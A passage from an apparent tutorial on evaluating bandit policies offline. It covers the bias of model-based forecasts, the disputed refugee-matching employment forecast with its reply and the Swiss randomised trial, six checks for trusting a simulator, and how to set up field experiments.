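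The proof lets drug 0 become rarer as the log grows, and it uses a penalty at least 64 times as large as that drug's share of the cases. A smaller penalty greatly reduces the promised gain. If the drug's share stays at 1%, solving the ridge equations for an unlimited log gives a promised gain of $0.18\,b$ for a penalty of 0.1, $0.13\,b$ for 0.01 and $0.03\,b$ for 0.001. An analyst with three coefficients and thousands of cases would have little reason to choose the largest of these penalties. Bastani and colleagues answer that real models have many more features, some of which will hardly vary in the log, and that strong regularisation is then necessary. They also note that two widely used methods, random forests and boosted trees, regularise implicitly. They agree that the bias disappears in the long run when the model family is right and the problem stays fixed.

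### What the four defences protect against

Each defence removes a real source of error, but none of them checks the model on the actions that the new policy will take.

| Defence | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate, stable, calibrated model | Large errors on the actions that are common in the log | Errors on rarely logged actions, which the policy may choose often |
| Random assignment | Confounding, provided that the analyst uses the propensities | Errors in the form of the reward model |
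| Rich model family | Errors of form, once there are enough data everywhere | Bias from regularisation where data are scarce |
| Sample splitting | The winner's curse from noise, for a fixed rule | Any error that the model makes in both samples |

The banner log also meets most of these conditions. The site assigned banners at random, the blind model's prediction for each banner matches that banner's average click rate on held-out visitors, and both halves of the log give 10.4% for A. The DR correction would have revealed the mistake by using the propensities, but a simulator fitted to the average rates does not use them.

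That correction works only if it is precise enough. Bastani and colleagues think the danger is greatest with a medium amount of data, enough for a model to look accurate but too little for IPS to reveal its error. In the log with the 1% floor, the blind model's estimate for "show A to everyone" was 11.9%. If that log had only 2,500 visitors, the standard error would be 0.9 points for the model and 2.9 points for IPS. A typical IPS interval would run from about 2% to 14%, which would contain both the truth and the false estimate, and the model's estimate would look more precise.

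### How common the practice is

To find out how often researchers evaluate policies this way, Bastani and colleagues searched the 2015 to 2024 issues of the journal *Management Science* for papers that estimate a model from data, use it to optimise a decision, and report the resulting improvement. The search returned 875 papers. A language model screened the titles and abstracts and kept 111, then the team read those in full and kept 55.

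Of the 55 papers, 53 used model-based evaluation. In 35 of these, the same model chose the policy and scored it. The other 18 used models from the same family for both. The most common justification was accuracy (25 papers), followed by stability (19) and calibration (7). Only 4 fitted the evaluation model to separate data. Nine reported confidence intervals for the improvement, but none accounted for the policy having been optimised. Eight of the 53 papers proposed algorithms that learn as they run, so they are the closest to the simulations of learners discussed here.

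The survey covers one journal and selects papers whose abstracts present the improvement as a main result, so the 96% may not apply elsewhere. It also counts which evaluation methods the papers used, not how often their results were wrong. Some of the 53 reported gains may be real, because a policy chosen with an imperfect model can still be better than the one it replaces. Bastani and colleagues nevertheless conclude that researchers should stop using model-based evaluation, and they support this with a simulation of refugee placement. One of the research teams whose forecasts they criticised has since replied with estimates that do not rely on a model.

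## Refugee matching: a disputed forecast

Governments that take in refugees decide where in the country each family will live. Some families must go where they have relatives or can get a service they need. The rest, known as free cases, can go to any location with places left. The authorities later record whether each refugee has found work in the city where they live, but never learn whether that person would have found work in another.

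In bandit terms, the refugee's background is the context, the location is the action and employment is the outcome. The data are bandit-type, but the assignment is made only once. An algorithm fits a model to past arrivals and uses it to place a new group, without adjusting its choices as that group's outcomes come in, so the quantity to estimate is the value of one fixed assignment. Because places are limited, sending one family to a city takes a place that another family could have had.

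### The 2018 forecast

Bansak, Ferwerda and colleagues proposed an algorithm for this task in *Improving refugee integration through data-driven algorithmic assignment*, which the journal *Science* published in January 2018. It has three stages:

1. For each location, fit a model that predicts from a refugee's background (such as age, gender, country of origin and language skills) whether they will find work there. Then use all of these models to predict each new arrival's chances in every location.
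2. Combine the predictions for each family into one score per location. The preferred score is the probability that at least one member finds work, assuming that the members' chances are independent.
3. Find the assignment with the highest average score, sending each location no more families than it actually received.

The third stage prevents the algorithm from sending everyone to the cities with the most jobs. Any gain has to come from what Bansak and colleagues call synergies, where some people do especially well in some places. In Switzerland, for example, they found that speaking French helped refugees more in French-speaking cantons than in German-speaking ones.

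The US data covered 33,782 working-age refugees whom one resettlement agency placed between 2011 and 2016. The models were fitted to earlier arrivals, and the test group was 919 free cases who arrived in the third quarter of 2016. Of these, 34% had work after 90 days, and the models predicted 48% under the algorithm's assignment, a relative increase of about 41%. Of 888 asylum seekers who arrived in Switzerland in 2013, 15% had work at the end of their third calendar year, and the models predicted 26% under the algorithm's assignment, a relative increase of about 73%.

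In both countries, the lower figure is an observed rate and the higher one is a prediction from the models that chose the assignment. The forecast is therefore a direct-method estimate, and the optimisation could favour assignments that look good only because of errors in the models. Bansak and colleagues repeated the analysis with other time periods, family scores and amounts of training data, and the models predicted considerable gains each time. These checks relied on the same kind of prediction, so they could not reveal an error common to all of them. Bansak and colleagues acknowledged that they had not tested the algorithm on new arrivals, and said a randomised trial would be the ideal test.

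### A simulated world with nothing to gain

Bastani and colleagues tested this kind of forecast on synthetic refugees for whom no assignment could raise employment. Each refugee's probability of finding work was

$$f(x, a) = \tfrac12 f_X(x) + \tfrac12 f_L(a),$$

where $f_X$ depends only on the refugee's background and $f_L$ only on the location. Some people and some places do better than others, but there are no synergies. With one place in each of two cities, the chances might look like this:

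| | City 1 | City 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Refugee who speaks English | 60% | 40% |
| Refugee who does not | 40% | 20% |

Sending the English speaker to city 1 and the other refugee to city 2 gives an average of (60% + 20%)/2 = 40%. Swapping them gives (40% + 40%)/2, which is also 40%. With thousands of refugees, swaps still don't change the average, as long as every place is filled.

Bastani and colleagues made the rest of the simulation resemble the 2018 US data. They drew backgrounds from the distributions that the *Science* study reported, used 43 locations with their reported shares of refugees, and chose the location effects to reproduce the differences in employment between locations. They fitted three types of model to 33,000 simulated refugees placed at random. For each of 250 groups of 1,000 free cases, they then used each fitted model to assign the cases and recorded the gain it predicted.

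The first type was a logistic regression with a LASSO penalty, which shrinks coefficients and sets many to zero. Another research team had used it for a similar tool at a different US agency and forecast gains of roughly 20% to 40%. The second type was honest random forests, which build each decision tree on one part of the data and estimate its outcomes on another. The third was boosted trees, the type used in the *Science* study.

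Bastani and colleagues also tried a check that the second team had used to support its forecast. They kept the assignment fixed, refitted the model to 250 resampled versions of the training data, and predicted the gain with each refitted model.

| Method | Predicted gain, when the true gain is zero | After refitting to resampled data |
|---|---|---|
| LASSO regression | Moderately too high | At least as far off |
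| Honest random forests | Moderately too high | Mostly corrected in this set-up |
| Boosted trees | Far too high, at around 60% | Lower, but still far too high |
| IPS | Right on average, but too noisy to be useful | Does not apply |

LASSO was the most stable of the three, and its refitted models made the same errors as the original model. Agreement between resampled models is therefore poor evidence that a forecast is right. Bastani and colleagues warn against concluding that honest forests are safe, because they produced large errors in both directions in other versions of the simulation.

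IPS was so noisy because few refugees had gone to the location that the algorithm chose for them. If the 43 locations were the same size, only about 23 of the 1,000 refugees would have done so by chance. If a third of those 23 had work, the estimated employment rate would have a standard error of about 10 percentage points, compared with the 14-point gain forecast for the US in 2018.

The simulation shows that the method can forecast a large gain when there is none. Bastani and colleagues say this result does not show that the real assignments were ineffective. Some synergies probably exist, as the Swiss language example suggests. The false gain of 60% is also larger than the 41% gain forecast for the real US refugees. Unless the real assignment would have lowered employment, the original models must have overstated the gain by less than the simulated ones did.

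### The reply

Bastani and colleagues sent their critique to both research teams before publishing it. In May 2026, one of the teams, Bansak, Paulson and colleagues, responded with *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*, which re-evaluated the US gains with IPS and DR.

They used two datasets. The first contained the 2018 study's own predictions and assignments for refugees who arrived between October 2015 and September 2016. The second covered all of 2016, with new models and new assignments. For the second, they tried both matching the whole year's arrivals at once and placing families one by one as they arrived, as an agency would have to.

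Bansak and colleagues used each location's share of past placements as its propensity, which is correct if the agency placed free cases without regard to their background. They defended this assumption with statistical checks and conversations with the agency's staff. Their IPS estimator was the self-normalised version, SNIPS.

Some locations received less than 1% of refugees, so a single match there had a weight of more than 100. To limit these weights, Bansak and colleagues also evaluated a version of the algorithm that merges the small locations. This version can assign a family to the merged group, but the location within the group is random.

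These are the estimated gains in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets. The observed employment rate was 33.7% in the first set and 34.2% in the second.

| Data and assignment | Model-based | IPS | DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 13.2 | 14.2 (−0.4 to 28.8) | 9.6 (−4.5 to 23.6) |
| Original data, small locations merged | 12.5 | 17.7 (4.2 to 31.1) | 14.6 (1.4 to 27.7) |
| 2016 data, matched all at once | 8.4 | 4.3 (−7.0 to 15.7) | 8.5 (0.0 to 17.0) |
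| 2016 data, all at once, small locations merged | 7.8 | 1.6 (−7.7 to 10.9) | 7.1 (0.2 to 13.9) |
| 2016 data, one by one | 6.8 | 8.9 (−2.1 to 20.0) | 11.3 (2.5 to 20.2) |
| 2016 data, one by one, small locations merged | 6.5 | 10.3 (0.3 to 20.3) | 14.5 (6.2 to 22.9) |

Bansak and colleagues conclude that the original forecast was not overly optimistic and report no evidence of the winner's curse. The estimates are consistent with that. If the models had greatly exaggerated the gains, IPS and DR should usually have been lower than the model-based figures. Across ten combinations, including four additional ones for which they estimated the propensities from refugees' backgrounds, DR was higher than the model-based figure in seven and IPS in six.

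However, these ten tests are not independent. The two data sets both include the arrivals from January to September 2016, and all the rows for a given set use the same people and outcomes.

The estimates are also very noisy. Matching everyone at once should work better than placing families one by one, because the algorithm knows who else is coming. The model-based estimates are consistent with this, but IPS and DR rank one-by-one placement higher, and with small locations merged, its DR estimate is twice that of matching everyone at once. Merging small locations limits what the algorithm can do, yet on the original data it raises the DR estimate from 9.6 to 14.6 points. Differences of this size are probably due to chance.

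The intervals are too wide to settle how accurate the forecast is. On the original data, DR lowers the model's forecast by 3.6 points, with a margin of error of 14 points. The model could therefore have overstated the gain by about 18 points, more than the whole forecast, or understated it by about 10. On the 2016 data, the correction is close to zero, but its margin of error is about 8.5 points, as large as the forecast.

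DR's standard error would have to fall from 7.2 to about 4.7 points to give an 80% chance of distinguishing a true gain of 13 points from zero. This would take roughly 2.3 times as many arrivals as the first set contains, or more than two years' worth.

Bansak and colleagues also report a variant of DR whose intervals exclude zero in every combination. On the original data, it gives a gain of 10.8 points, with an interval from 1.1 to 20.6. The variant replaces each location's propensity with the share of refugees actually assigned there among those the algorithm would send there. If none were, the variant makes no correction for that location and relies only on the model's disputed predictions.

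### Can shrinkage explain the agreement?

Bansak and colleagues suggest that their models avoided the winner's curse by understating synergies. Boosted trees add many small decision trees, each scaled down, which tends to pull predictions towards the average. A model could then detect enough of the synergies to find a good assignment but underestimate their strength, so the assignment would do better than forecast.

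For the 2016 data, they used Bayesian additive regression trees (BART). They point out that a Bayesian model's predictions resist the winner's curse if its prior is reasonable.

This explanation is possible, but shrinkage can also create synergies that don't exist. Suppose, in the two-city example, that city 1 has received many refugees and its model predicts the correct 60% and 40%. City 2 has received few, so its model shrinks both predictions to the city's average of 30%. The algorithm sends the English speaker to city 1 and the other refugee to city 2, and forecasts an average of (60% + 30%)/2 = 45%. The true average is 40% for either assignment. Because the model understates how much English matters in city 2, sending the non-speaker there appears to raise the average. The same error occurs in the ridge regression example that Bastani and colleagues constructed with two equally good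 drugs.

The 2018 study fitted a separate model for each location, which can produce this error because some locations had far fewer refugees than others. For the 2016 data, Bansak and colleagues fitted one shared model to all the small locations, which should reduce the error.

The critique's objection to the method therefore holds. An analyst could forecast a 40% gain even if no assignment could help, so the 2018 forecast was weak evidence by itself. The reply supplies estimates that do not depend on the model being right, and most of them point to a real gain. These estimates make it unlikely that every version of the forecast was badly inflated, but they are too imprecise to show that the forecast was accurate.

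### The Swiss trial

The randomised trial called for in the 2018 study took place in Switzerland. The Immigration Policy Lab (2018), the research group behind the algorithm, announced in May 2018 that the Swiss State Secretariat for Migration would start testing it that autumn. Random assignment began in January 2020 and ended in June 2023. Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2026) published the results in September 2026 as *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial*.

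When a placement officer entered an eligible case (a family or a single person), a computer randomly displayed either a recommendation from GeoMatch, the tool based on the 2018 method, or a canton picked at random from those with places left. The random pick is close to the customary procedure. Officers did not know which kind of recommendation they were seeing and could overrule it, but they followed it in about 97% of cases.

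The two groups had separate but identical quotas for each canton and origin group, so they never competed for the same places. The GeoMatch group also could not do better merely because more of its members went to cantons with more jobs.

The main analysis covers the first 2,000 cases with complete outcomes. The researchers registered their main measure, the share of months employed over the first three years, before seeing any outcomes.

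| Measure | Customary placement | Gain from GeoMatch, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of months employed over three years, all cases | 22.3% | 2.2 (0.05 to 4.3) |
| The same, for cases placed in 2022 and 2023 | 22.3% | 3.9 (1.1 to 6.7) |
| At least one adult in the case employed in month 36 | 47.7% | 5.2 (1.1 to 9.2) |
| Individual adults employed in month 36 | 44.8% | 4.6 (0.8 to 8.5) |

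The result for the main measure is positive, but its interval only just excludes zero. When the researchers counted individual adults instead of cases, the gain was 1.95 points, with an interval from −0.1 to 4.0.

The later cases did better, but the registered plan did not include this comparison. For cases placed in 2020 and 2021, the effect was indistinguishable from zero. Bansak and colleagues attribute this to the pandemic, because the models were trained on data from a labour market that no longer existed. The plan included a warning that this might happen, which makes the explanation more credible.

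The 2018 forecast for Switzerland was a gain of 11 percentage points in third-year employment. The closest measure in the trial, the employment of individual adults in month 36, rose by 4.6 points, and 11 points is outside the interval. The relative gain fell even further short of the forecast, at about 10% instead of 73%, mostly because 45% of the control group had work by then, compared with 15% of the 2013 arrivals.

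The trial tested a more restricted system than the 2018 one, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole shortfall to the winner's curse. The 2018 assignment could send more people of one origin to cantons where that group does well, but the trial's quotas prevented this. The 2018 algorithm also matched a whole year's arrivals at once, while the trial placed people one by one. The deployed models had fewer predictors, with no information on education, past jobs or knowledge of the local language.

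A fairer test compares the gain that the deployed models predicted for the placements they influenced with the gain that followed. For cases placed in 2022 and 2023, the models predicted 3.0 points and the trial measured 3.9, so this model-based forecast, of the kind that Bastani and colleagues criticise, did not overstate the measured gain. But the interval runs from 1.1 to 6.7 points, so the true gain could be about a third of the forecast or more than double it. For cases placed during the pandemic, the same models also predicted a gain, and the trial found none. IPS and DR would have made the same mistake even with perfect propensities and a very large log from before 2020, because they also assume that the relation between background, location and employment stays the same.

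The tool still looks worthwhile at the lower figure. Bansak and colleagues assume it costs 50 Swiss francs per adult to run, and estimate that the extra employment saves the government about 1,300 francs per adult after that cost. The calculation uses the individual gain of 1.95 points, which may not be above zero, so the savings are uncertain too.

As far as Bansak and colleagues know, no other randomised trial has tested algorithmic refugee matching. The Swiss result makes it more plausible that matching can help in the US. However, the 2018 US forecast was for employment after only 90 days, a different outcome from the Swiss trial's, and for an agency without the Swiss quotas. The evidence for the size of the US gain is still the IPS and DR estimates.

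## Testing a simulator before relying on it

The results of the Swiss trial came more than eight years after the 2018 refugee forecast. Most evaluators can't wait that long, but they can find many of a simulator's faults using the log they already have. *The Two Roles of Simulators in RL* (2025) argues that simulation does not guarantee success but can rule out options that never had a chance. Six checks help an evaluator decide whether to trust a particular simulator for more than ruling out options.

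### Check 1: run the logged policy

The logging policy is a natural first test because its reward is already known. The evaluator can run it in the simulator for as many rounds as the log contains, repeat this many times, and see where the recorded reward falls among the simulated ones. It is best to compare against cases held back from the fitting, because most fitted models reproduce the averages of their own data. If a learner collected the log, the evaluator should rerun the learner itself and treat the recorded reward as one draw from the distribution of runs.

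A recorded total reward outside the range of 95% of the simulated runs is a sign that the simulator is wrong, but a simulator can match the total and still have a serious fault. The simulator built from the misleading averages in the banner log, 10.4% for A and 9.2% for B, passes this test. The logging policy showed each banner to half of the visitors, so the simulator's expected click rate under that policy is 9.8%, exactly the recorded rate.

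The comparison therefore has to cover each combination of context and action. For new visitors who saw A, the simulator gives 10.4% and the log gives 4%, with a standard error of 0.6 points. The remedy here is to add visitor type to the simulator and refit it. If every combination is off by a similar amount, the log itself may be wrong, for example because someone extracted it before late outcomes had arrived. Passing this check is no evidence that the simulator is accurate for actions the logging policy rarely took.

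### Check 2: remove the effect and look for a gain

The next test is to run the whole evaluation on a version of the problem in which no policy can outperform another. Bastani and colleagues did this with synthetic refugees. If a fixed policy collected the log and there are only a few kinds of context, the analyst can create this version by shuffling the outcomes among the cases within each context. The contexts, actions and propensities stay the same, but outcomes now depend only on the context, so every policy has the same true value. The analyst then fits the simulator to the shuffled log, runs the learner in it and records the forecast gain. The average gain over a few hundred shuffles is the bias of the method.

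In the shuffled banner log, new visitors click 8.8% of the time and returning visitors 10.8%, whichever banner they saw. An evaluator who ignores visitor type would estimate 0.2 × 8.8% + 0.8 × 10.8% = 10.4% for A and 9.2% for B. The simulator would then predict that showing A to everyone would raise the click rate by 0.6 points from the current 9.8%. With these numbers, it predicted the same gain from the real log, so the original forecast was not evidence that the learner would help.

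The evaluator should shuffle within contexts, not across the whole log. Mixing all the visitors would give both types a click rate of 9.8%, and the false gain would disappear because it comes from the difference between the two types. When contexts rarely repeat, the evaluator can instead draw outcomes from a model that predicts them from the context alone.

Subtracting the null test's bias from the real forecast may not correct it, because the two errors need not be equal. Here the bias is 0.6 points in the null test, but the real forecast for showing A to everyone is 2.4 points too high. It is better to fix the method by adding the missing context or using the propensities. Published corrections for the winner's curse won't remove the bias. Bastani and colleagues point out that nearly all of them assume the model's predictions are unbiased, which is reasonable when comparing a few treatments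 that everyone would get, but not when a rule tailors the treatment to each person.

### Check 3: cross the learners with several truths

An evaluator should run every candidate learner in each of several simulated worlds. The worlds should include at least one that each learner's belief model can represent and at least one that it can't. The numbers below are illustrative. Each learner shows A or B by coin flip to the first 1,000 of 10,000 visitors and then settles on what did best. Two learners flip coins for another 1,000 visitors after the halfway point and then choose again.

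| | One rate per banner (A 12%, B 8%) | Rates depend on visitor type (A 4% and 12%, B 10% and 6%) | A and B swap rates halfway (12% and 8%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One banner for everyone | **11.7%** | 8.0% | 9.8% |
| One banner per visitor type | 11.6% | **10.7%** | 9.8% |
| One banner for everyone, retested | 11.5% | 8.0% | **11.5%** |
| One banner per visitor type, retested | 11.4% | 10.4% | 11.4% |
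| Current system | 10.0% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

The learner whose assumptions best match the simulated truth performs best in each column. An evaluator who simulated only the first truth would choose the simplest learner, which does worse than the current system under the other two. If the ranking changes from column to column, the simulator fails the test, because the simulation alone can't show which learner is best.

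One response is to find out which truth is closest to reality. Another is to choose the learner with the smallest shortfall in its worst column. The learner that chooses per visitor type and retests never comes first, but it is always within 0.4 points of the best and is the only one that beats the current system in all three columns. Its results in the table are slightly too favorable because its retest comes exactly when the rates swap. If the swap came after 7,500 visitors, its average would be 10.5%, and the simplest learner would lead again with 10.8%.

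Ghosh and colleagues recommend a similar procedure for health apps. They build a "digital twin", a simulator based on data from earlier deployments, and vary the size of the treatment effects, the differences between people, the drift in contexts, and how much data is missing or late. Each combination is a separate environment that domain experts consider plausible. They tune the algorithms across these environments and choose among them, balancing performance against criteria such as fairness and stability. Tuning and choosing on the same environments will tend to make the chosen algorithm's score too high, so it makes sense to keep a few environments out of the tuning.

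### Runs that settle in different places

Averages like those in the table can hide differences between runs. One cause is the instability that Guo and Xu found in LinUCB, whose estimates may never settle when its model is wrong. One of their examples has two actions and a context that is either −4 or 1 with equal probability. The better action has an average reward of 0.5 in both contexts and the worse one 0.083. The learner is LinUCB, with each action given at least a 1% chance of being chosen. It assumes that an action's reward is a slope times the context, with no constant term, so it can't represent either action's average reward, which is the same in both contexts.

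Guo and Xu ran this learner 2,500 times for 10,000 rounds each. The estimated slopes formed two separate clusters, and so did the probabilities of choosing an action in context −4. When they chose actions at random instead, there was only one cluster.

The cause is a feedback loop between the estimates and the choices. Suppose early luck leads the learner to take the better action mostly in context 1. The fitted slope is then about 0.41, which is roughly right in context 1 but predicts a reward of −1.65 in context −4. The learner therefore avoids the action in context −4 and collects hardly any data that would correct the slope. If it instead takes the action mostly in context −4 early on, the slope is about −0.12. This predicts the right reward in context −4 but a negative one in context 1, so the learner avoids the action in context 1.

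Either way, the learner takes the better action in only about half of the rounds. It earns about 0.29 per round, the same as choosing at random, when it could have earned 0.5. The average reward would look stable across runs, even though the learner takes the better action in different contexts in different runs. Evaluators should therefore also plot the final estimates, or the choice probabilities in a few fixed contexts, across many runs. Two clusters that persist as the horizon grows are a sign of this problem. A simulator whose rewards followed the learner's model would not show it, because the true slope would be the same in both contexts.

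Changing the learner can help. Guo and Xu prove that epsilon-greedy, UCB and Thompson sampling settle if they ignore the context, one action is clearly best, and the exploration floor does not shrink too fast. Learners that use the context also settle if they have a fixed exploration floor and a smooth enough choice rule. Softmax, for example, gives each action a probability proportional to $e^{s/\gamma}$, where $s$ is the estimated reward and a larger $\gamma$ makes the choice smoother. However, the estimates may settle on wrong values, and a very smooth rule chooses almost at random.

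### Check 4: fit on one period and test on a later one

A random split of the log can't reveal change over time, because both halves contain the same mixture of periods. In the earlier two-week example, A got 10 clicks from 500 new visitors in the first week and 6 from 100 in the second. Random halves of that log would each show a click rate of about 2.7%. A simulator fitted to the first week would predict 2 clicks in the second. If the rate had not changed, 6 or more clicks would occur less than 2% of the time.

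The evaluator should fit the simulator to the earlier part of the log and check its predictions against the later part, covering both the outcomes of the policy that ran and the differences between actions. The differences matter more for choosing a learner. If every banner's click rate has fallen by the same amount, refitting to recent data is usually enough.

If the differences themselves have changed, the evaluator can shorten the forecast horizon, add drift of the observed size to the simulator, or prefer a learner that keeps exploring. This check finds only changes that the log already contains, so no split of the Swiss refugee data from before 2020 would have revealed the coming pandemic.

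### Check 5: add delay, drift and the effects of past actions

Many simulators assume that each outcome arrives immediately and that each action affects only its own case. The evaluator should relax these assumptions separately and then together, varying the delay and the spillover between cases from zero to somewhat above the levels estimated from the log.

Delay is the easiest to add, because the log usually records when outcomes arrived. Suppose each outcome arrives 1,000 visitors late, and the coin-flip learner keeps flipping until it has its first 1,000 outcomes. On the banner site, its average over 2,000 visitors would be 8% instead of 9.5%, well below the current system's 9.8%. Over 10,000 visitors it would be 10.4% instead of 10.7%, so the same delay matters much less on a longer run.

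If the logging policy chose actions at random, an evaluator can also use the log to test whether past actions matter. Among users who got the same action today, the test compares the outcomes of those who got a suggestion yesterday with the outcomes of those who did not. A clear difference means that the effect of one action carries over to the next. The simulator then needs something like the running total of recent suggestions in the HeartSteps test bed.

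The learner fails if it performs worse than the current system under any plausible combination of delay, drift and effects from past actions. Updating it more often may help with delay, and more exploration may help with drift. If past actions have large effects, the evaluator should consider a learner that plans ahead.

### Check 6: compare fixed rules with IPS or DR

The log can also provide estimates that do not depend on the simulator being right. An evaluator can run several fixed rules in the simulator and compare each rule's simulated value with its IPS or DR estimate from the log. The rules should include some that the learner reached at the end of simulated runs, because those favour actions whose rewards the simulator may overestimate. Building the simulator and choosing the rules on one half of the log, then computing IPS or DR on the other half, avoids the winner's curse.

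When DR uses the simulator's predictions as its reward model, the DR estimate differs from the simulator's estimate by the DR correction. A correction of more than about two standard errors in either direction is a sign that the simulator is failing. For the policy that shows A to everyone, the simulator that ignores visitor type needs a correction of −2.4 points, with a standard error of 0.4 if the evaluator scores 10,000 visitors, so it clearly fails.

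A simulator can also pass because estimates from the log are too imprecise to reveal its errors. In the 2,500-visitor log with the 1% floor, an error of up to about 6 points would usually go unnoticed, so evaluators should report the standard error with the result.

If the simulator fails, the doubly robust (DR) estimate is the better one for the fixed rules. The evaluator has to repair the simulator before using it to evaluate the learner itself. If part of the log is uniformly random, replay provides a further test of the simulator, as long as the simulation runs for the same short horizon as the replay.

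### Which errors real trials can fix

When the log is too weak to settle the matter, the remaining option is to collect new data. Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim-to-Real Gap & Think Like a Scientist*, ask when this is worthwhile. They consider a simulator built from records in which past operators reacted to something the simulator does not include. Let $\hat\mu(x,a)$ be the simulator's average outcome for action $a$ in context $x$, $\mu(x,a)$ the true average if the action is assigned at random, and $\bar\mu(x,a)$ the average that an unlimited amount of the historical data would show. Then

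$$|\hat\mu-\mu| \;\le\; |\mu-\bar\mu| \;+\; |\hat\mu-\bar\mu|.$$

The term $|\mu-\bar\mu|$ is the error from using historical data to predict outcomes in deployment, and randomised trials can identify it. With $n$ trials of an action in a context, the uncertainty about this error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The term $|\hat\mu-\bar\mu|$ is the misspecification residual, the mismatch between the simulator and its own data. Further interaction does not reduce it, because it comes from the form of the model.

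The banner simulator with one click rate per banner reproduces the logged average exactly, so its 2.4-point error for A comes entirely from the historical data. A trial that assigned banners by coin flip would reveal it. By contrast, Bastani and colleagues fitted a straight line to a peaked dose curve using a log in which doses were already random. That error is all residual, and more patients would produce the same line. The residual is permanent only if the evaluator keeps the same model, and someone who saw that the highest dose had no benefit could replace the line with a curve.

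Parikh and colleagues advise running trials when the error in the historical data dominates. If the residual dominates, the evaluator should change the model first. Breaking down check 1 by context and action gives a rough measure of the residual wherever the log has enough data.

When trials are limited, they propose spending them where they most reduce the uncertainty about the value of the policy that the operator wants to deploy. For a fixed rule $\pi$ in a bandit problem, this amounts to choosing the numbers of trials $n_{x,a}$ that minimise

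$$\sum_{x,a} \frac{\big[p(x)\,\pi(a\mid x)\big]^2}{1/s_{x,a}^2 + n_{x,a}/\sigma_{x,a}^2},$$

where $s_{x,a}^2$ is the current uncertainty (as a variance) about the average outcome and $\sigma_{x,a}^2$ is the variance of a single outcome. An uncertain combination that the rule never uses gets no trials.

In the banner log of 10,000 visitors with the 1% floor, the estimate for showing A to everyone had a standard error of 1.41 points, nearly all of it because few new visitors saw A. Assigning banners by coin flip to another 1,000 visitors would reduce the standard error to 0.61 points and lose about 30 clicks. Showing A to 500 new visitors would lose the same number of clicks and reduce it to 0.48 points.

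Parikh and colleagues tested the design in two synthetic problems. In one, an operator stocked vending machines using a simulator that captured less than half of the demand at two of five machines. Over 100 days, the designed trials earned 77% of what an all-knowing operator would have earned, compared with 89% for following the simulator. Over 1,600 days, the trials earned 75%, compared with 38% for following the simulator and 71% for refitting it to data from its own policy. The trials took about 800 days to pay for themselves.

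In the other problem, teams tested for HIV, and the simulator put prevalence at 2% in a region where it was 30%. After 400 days, the refitted simulator had led teams to 58% of the cases that an all-knowing planner would have found, compared with 85% for the designed trials. Teams guided by the refitted simulator rarely visited the region, so they collected little data that could have corrected the simulator.

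A later version of the paper, *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026), changes some of this advice. The original argued that refitting eventually corrects errors in situations the current policy visits. The revision shows that this can fail when the error concerns an action the policy does not take there. For example, a site that shows only A collects no data on whether B has improved.

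The revision also uses 999 simulated vending machines to test whether the simulator helps choose trials. When mistakes were expensive and demand had shifted at many machines, picking trials at random from a list of candidates did as well as picking those with the highest simulated gain. The simulator was still useful for deciding whether to run a trial and estimating its cost. The paper therefore recommends setting a budget for the loss and fixing the sample, period and randomisation in advance, though refitting is enough if mistakes are cheap.

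When nothing had changed, such trials reduced the value by about 2% in most cases. UCB achieved 16% to 30% less value than following the simulator, and Thompson sampling achieved 87% to 96% less. Both algorithms ran with only one setting, so better tuning might narrow the gap. All of these results come from invented environments, and the point at which a trial becomes worthwhile could be quite different in a real business.

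### What a report should state

Readers can't judge a simulated result without knowing where the simulator's true outcomes came from. A report of simulated results should say whether each set of true outcomes came from a fitted model, observed rates or an assumption, and which actions had little data behind them. It should also say whether the simulator and the learner's belief model share a form, a prior, a set of features or the data used to fit them.

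The report should include results for every truth the evaluator tried, including those in which the learner lost. For each one, it should give the average, the spread between runs and the gain over the current system at the planned horizon. It should also give the outcome of the six checks and the size of error each could have detected. Ghosh and colleagues add that other people should be able to rerun the simulation with the same data, code and random seeds and get identical results.

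A report on a learner that picks one banner per visitor type might include this passage: "The main simulation uses click rates from the log, with one rate for each banner and visitor type. The learner assumes the same structure, so this simulation cannot show what happens if clicks depend on anything else. The other two simulations use click behavior that we assumed. Over 10,000 visitors, the learner's click rate ranged from 9.8% to 11.6% across the three simulations, and its gain over the current system ranged from −0.2 to +1.6 percentage points. The learner got a lower click rate than the current system when the better banner changed halfway through."

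## Checking the forecast in a field experiment

A field experiment randomly divides real cases between the learner and a control and runs both at the same time, so it measures what the other methods can only estimate. *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods* (2026) describes the usual practice as screening candidates offline and leaving the final decision to a live test, because offline estimates are far less accurate.

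### Setting up the test

The control is normally the system that would otherwise run. Some tests instead give every action the same share of cases, but any learner that finds one good action will beat that control. To find out whether using the context helps, the operator needs a third group with a learner that ignores the context.

*When Offline Evaluation Misleads* explains why comparing a contextual learner with one fixed message is not enough to show that personalisation helps. If it is unclear from the data which message is best overall, a learner that varies its messages gains partly by not sending everyone the wrong one. That gain looks like a benefit of personalisation, but the team reproduced it in simulated data where personalisation had no benefit.

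Each learner should learn only from its own cases. If it also trained on the control's outcomes, it would benefit from the control's exploration, which would end once the learner took over all the traffic. Abensur and colleagues call this "vicarious reinforcement". Their company, Outbrain, attaches a test number and a version number to every action and outcome, and each learner reads only the records with its own numbers.

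The operator must also choose what to randomize, such as page views, sessions or people. Randomizing page views gives the most cases, but the same person can end up in both groups. If the learner shows someone a banner on Monday that leads to a click on Tuesday, that click may be counted toward the control. Randomizing people avoids this, but the operator must then compute the standard error with each person as one case, however many pages they view.

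The plan should also cover breakdowns. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*, describe how they did this for Oralytics, the toothbrushing app. The trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024 with 79 participants, and the team had registered the algorithm beforehand, so they wanted to avoid improvised changes. They fixed three fallbacks in advance:

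- If the app did not receive a new schedule of prompts, it followed the last one.
- If the system could not build a schedule, it sent each prompt with probability 0.5.
- If data arrived damaged, the system stored them but left them out of the learner's updates.

All three were used. An outage in November affected 23 participants, and another in January affected 24. A separate fault made seven participants' data unusable.

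### How much traffic, and for how long

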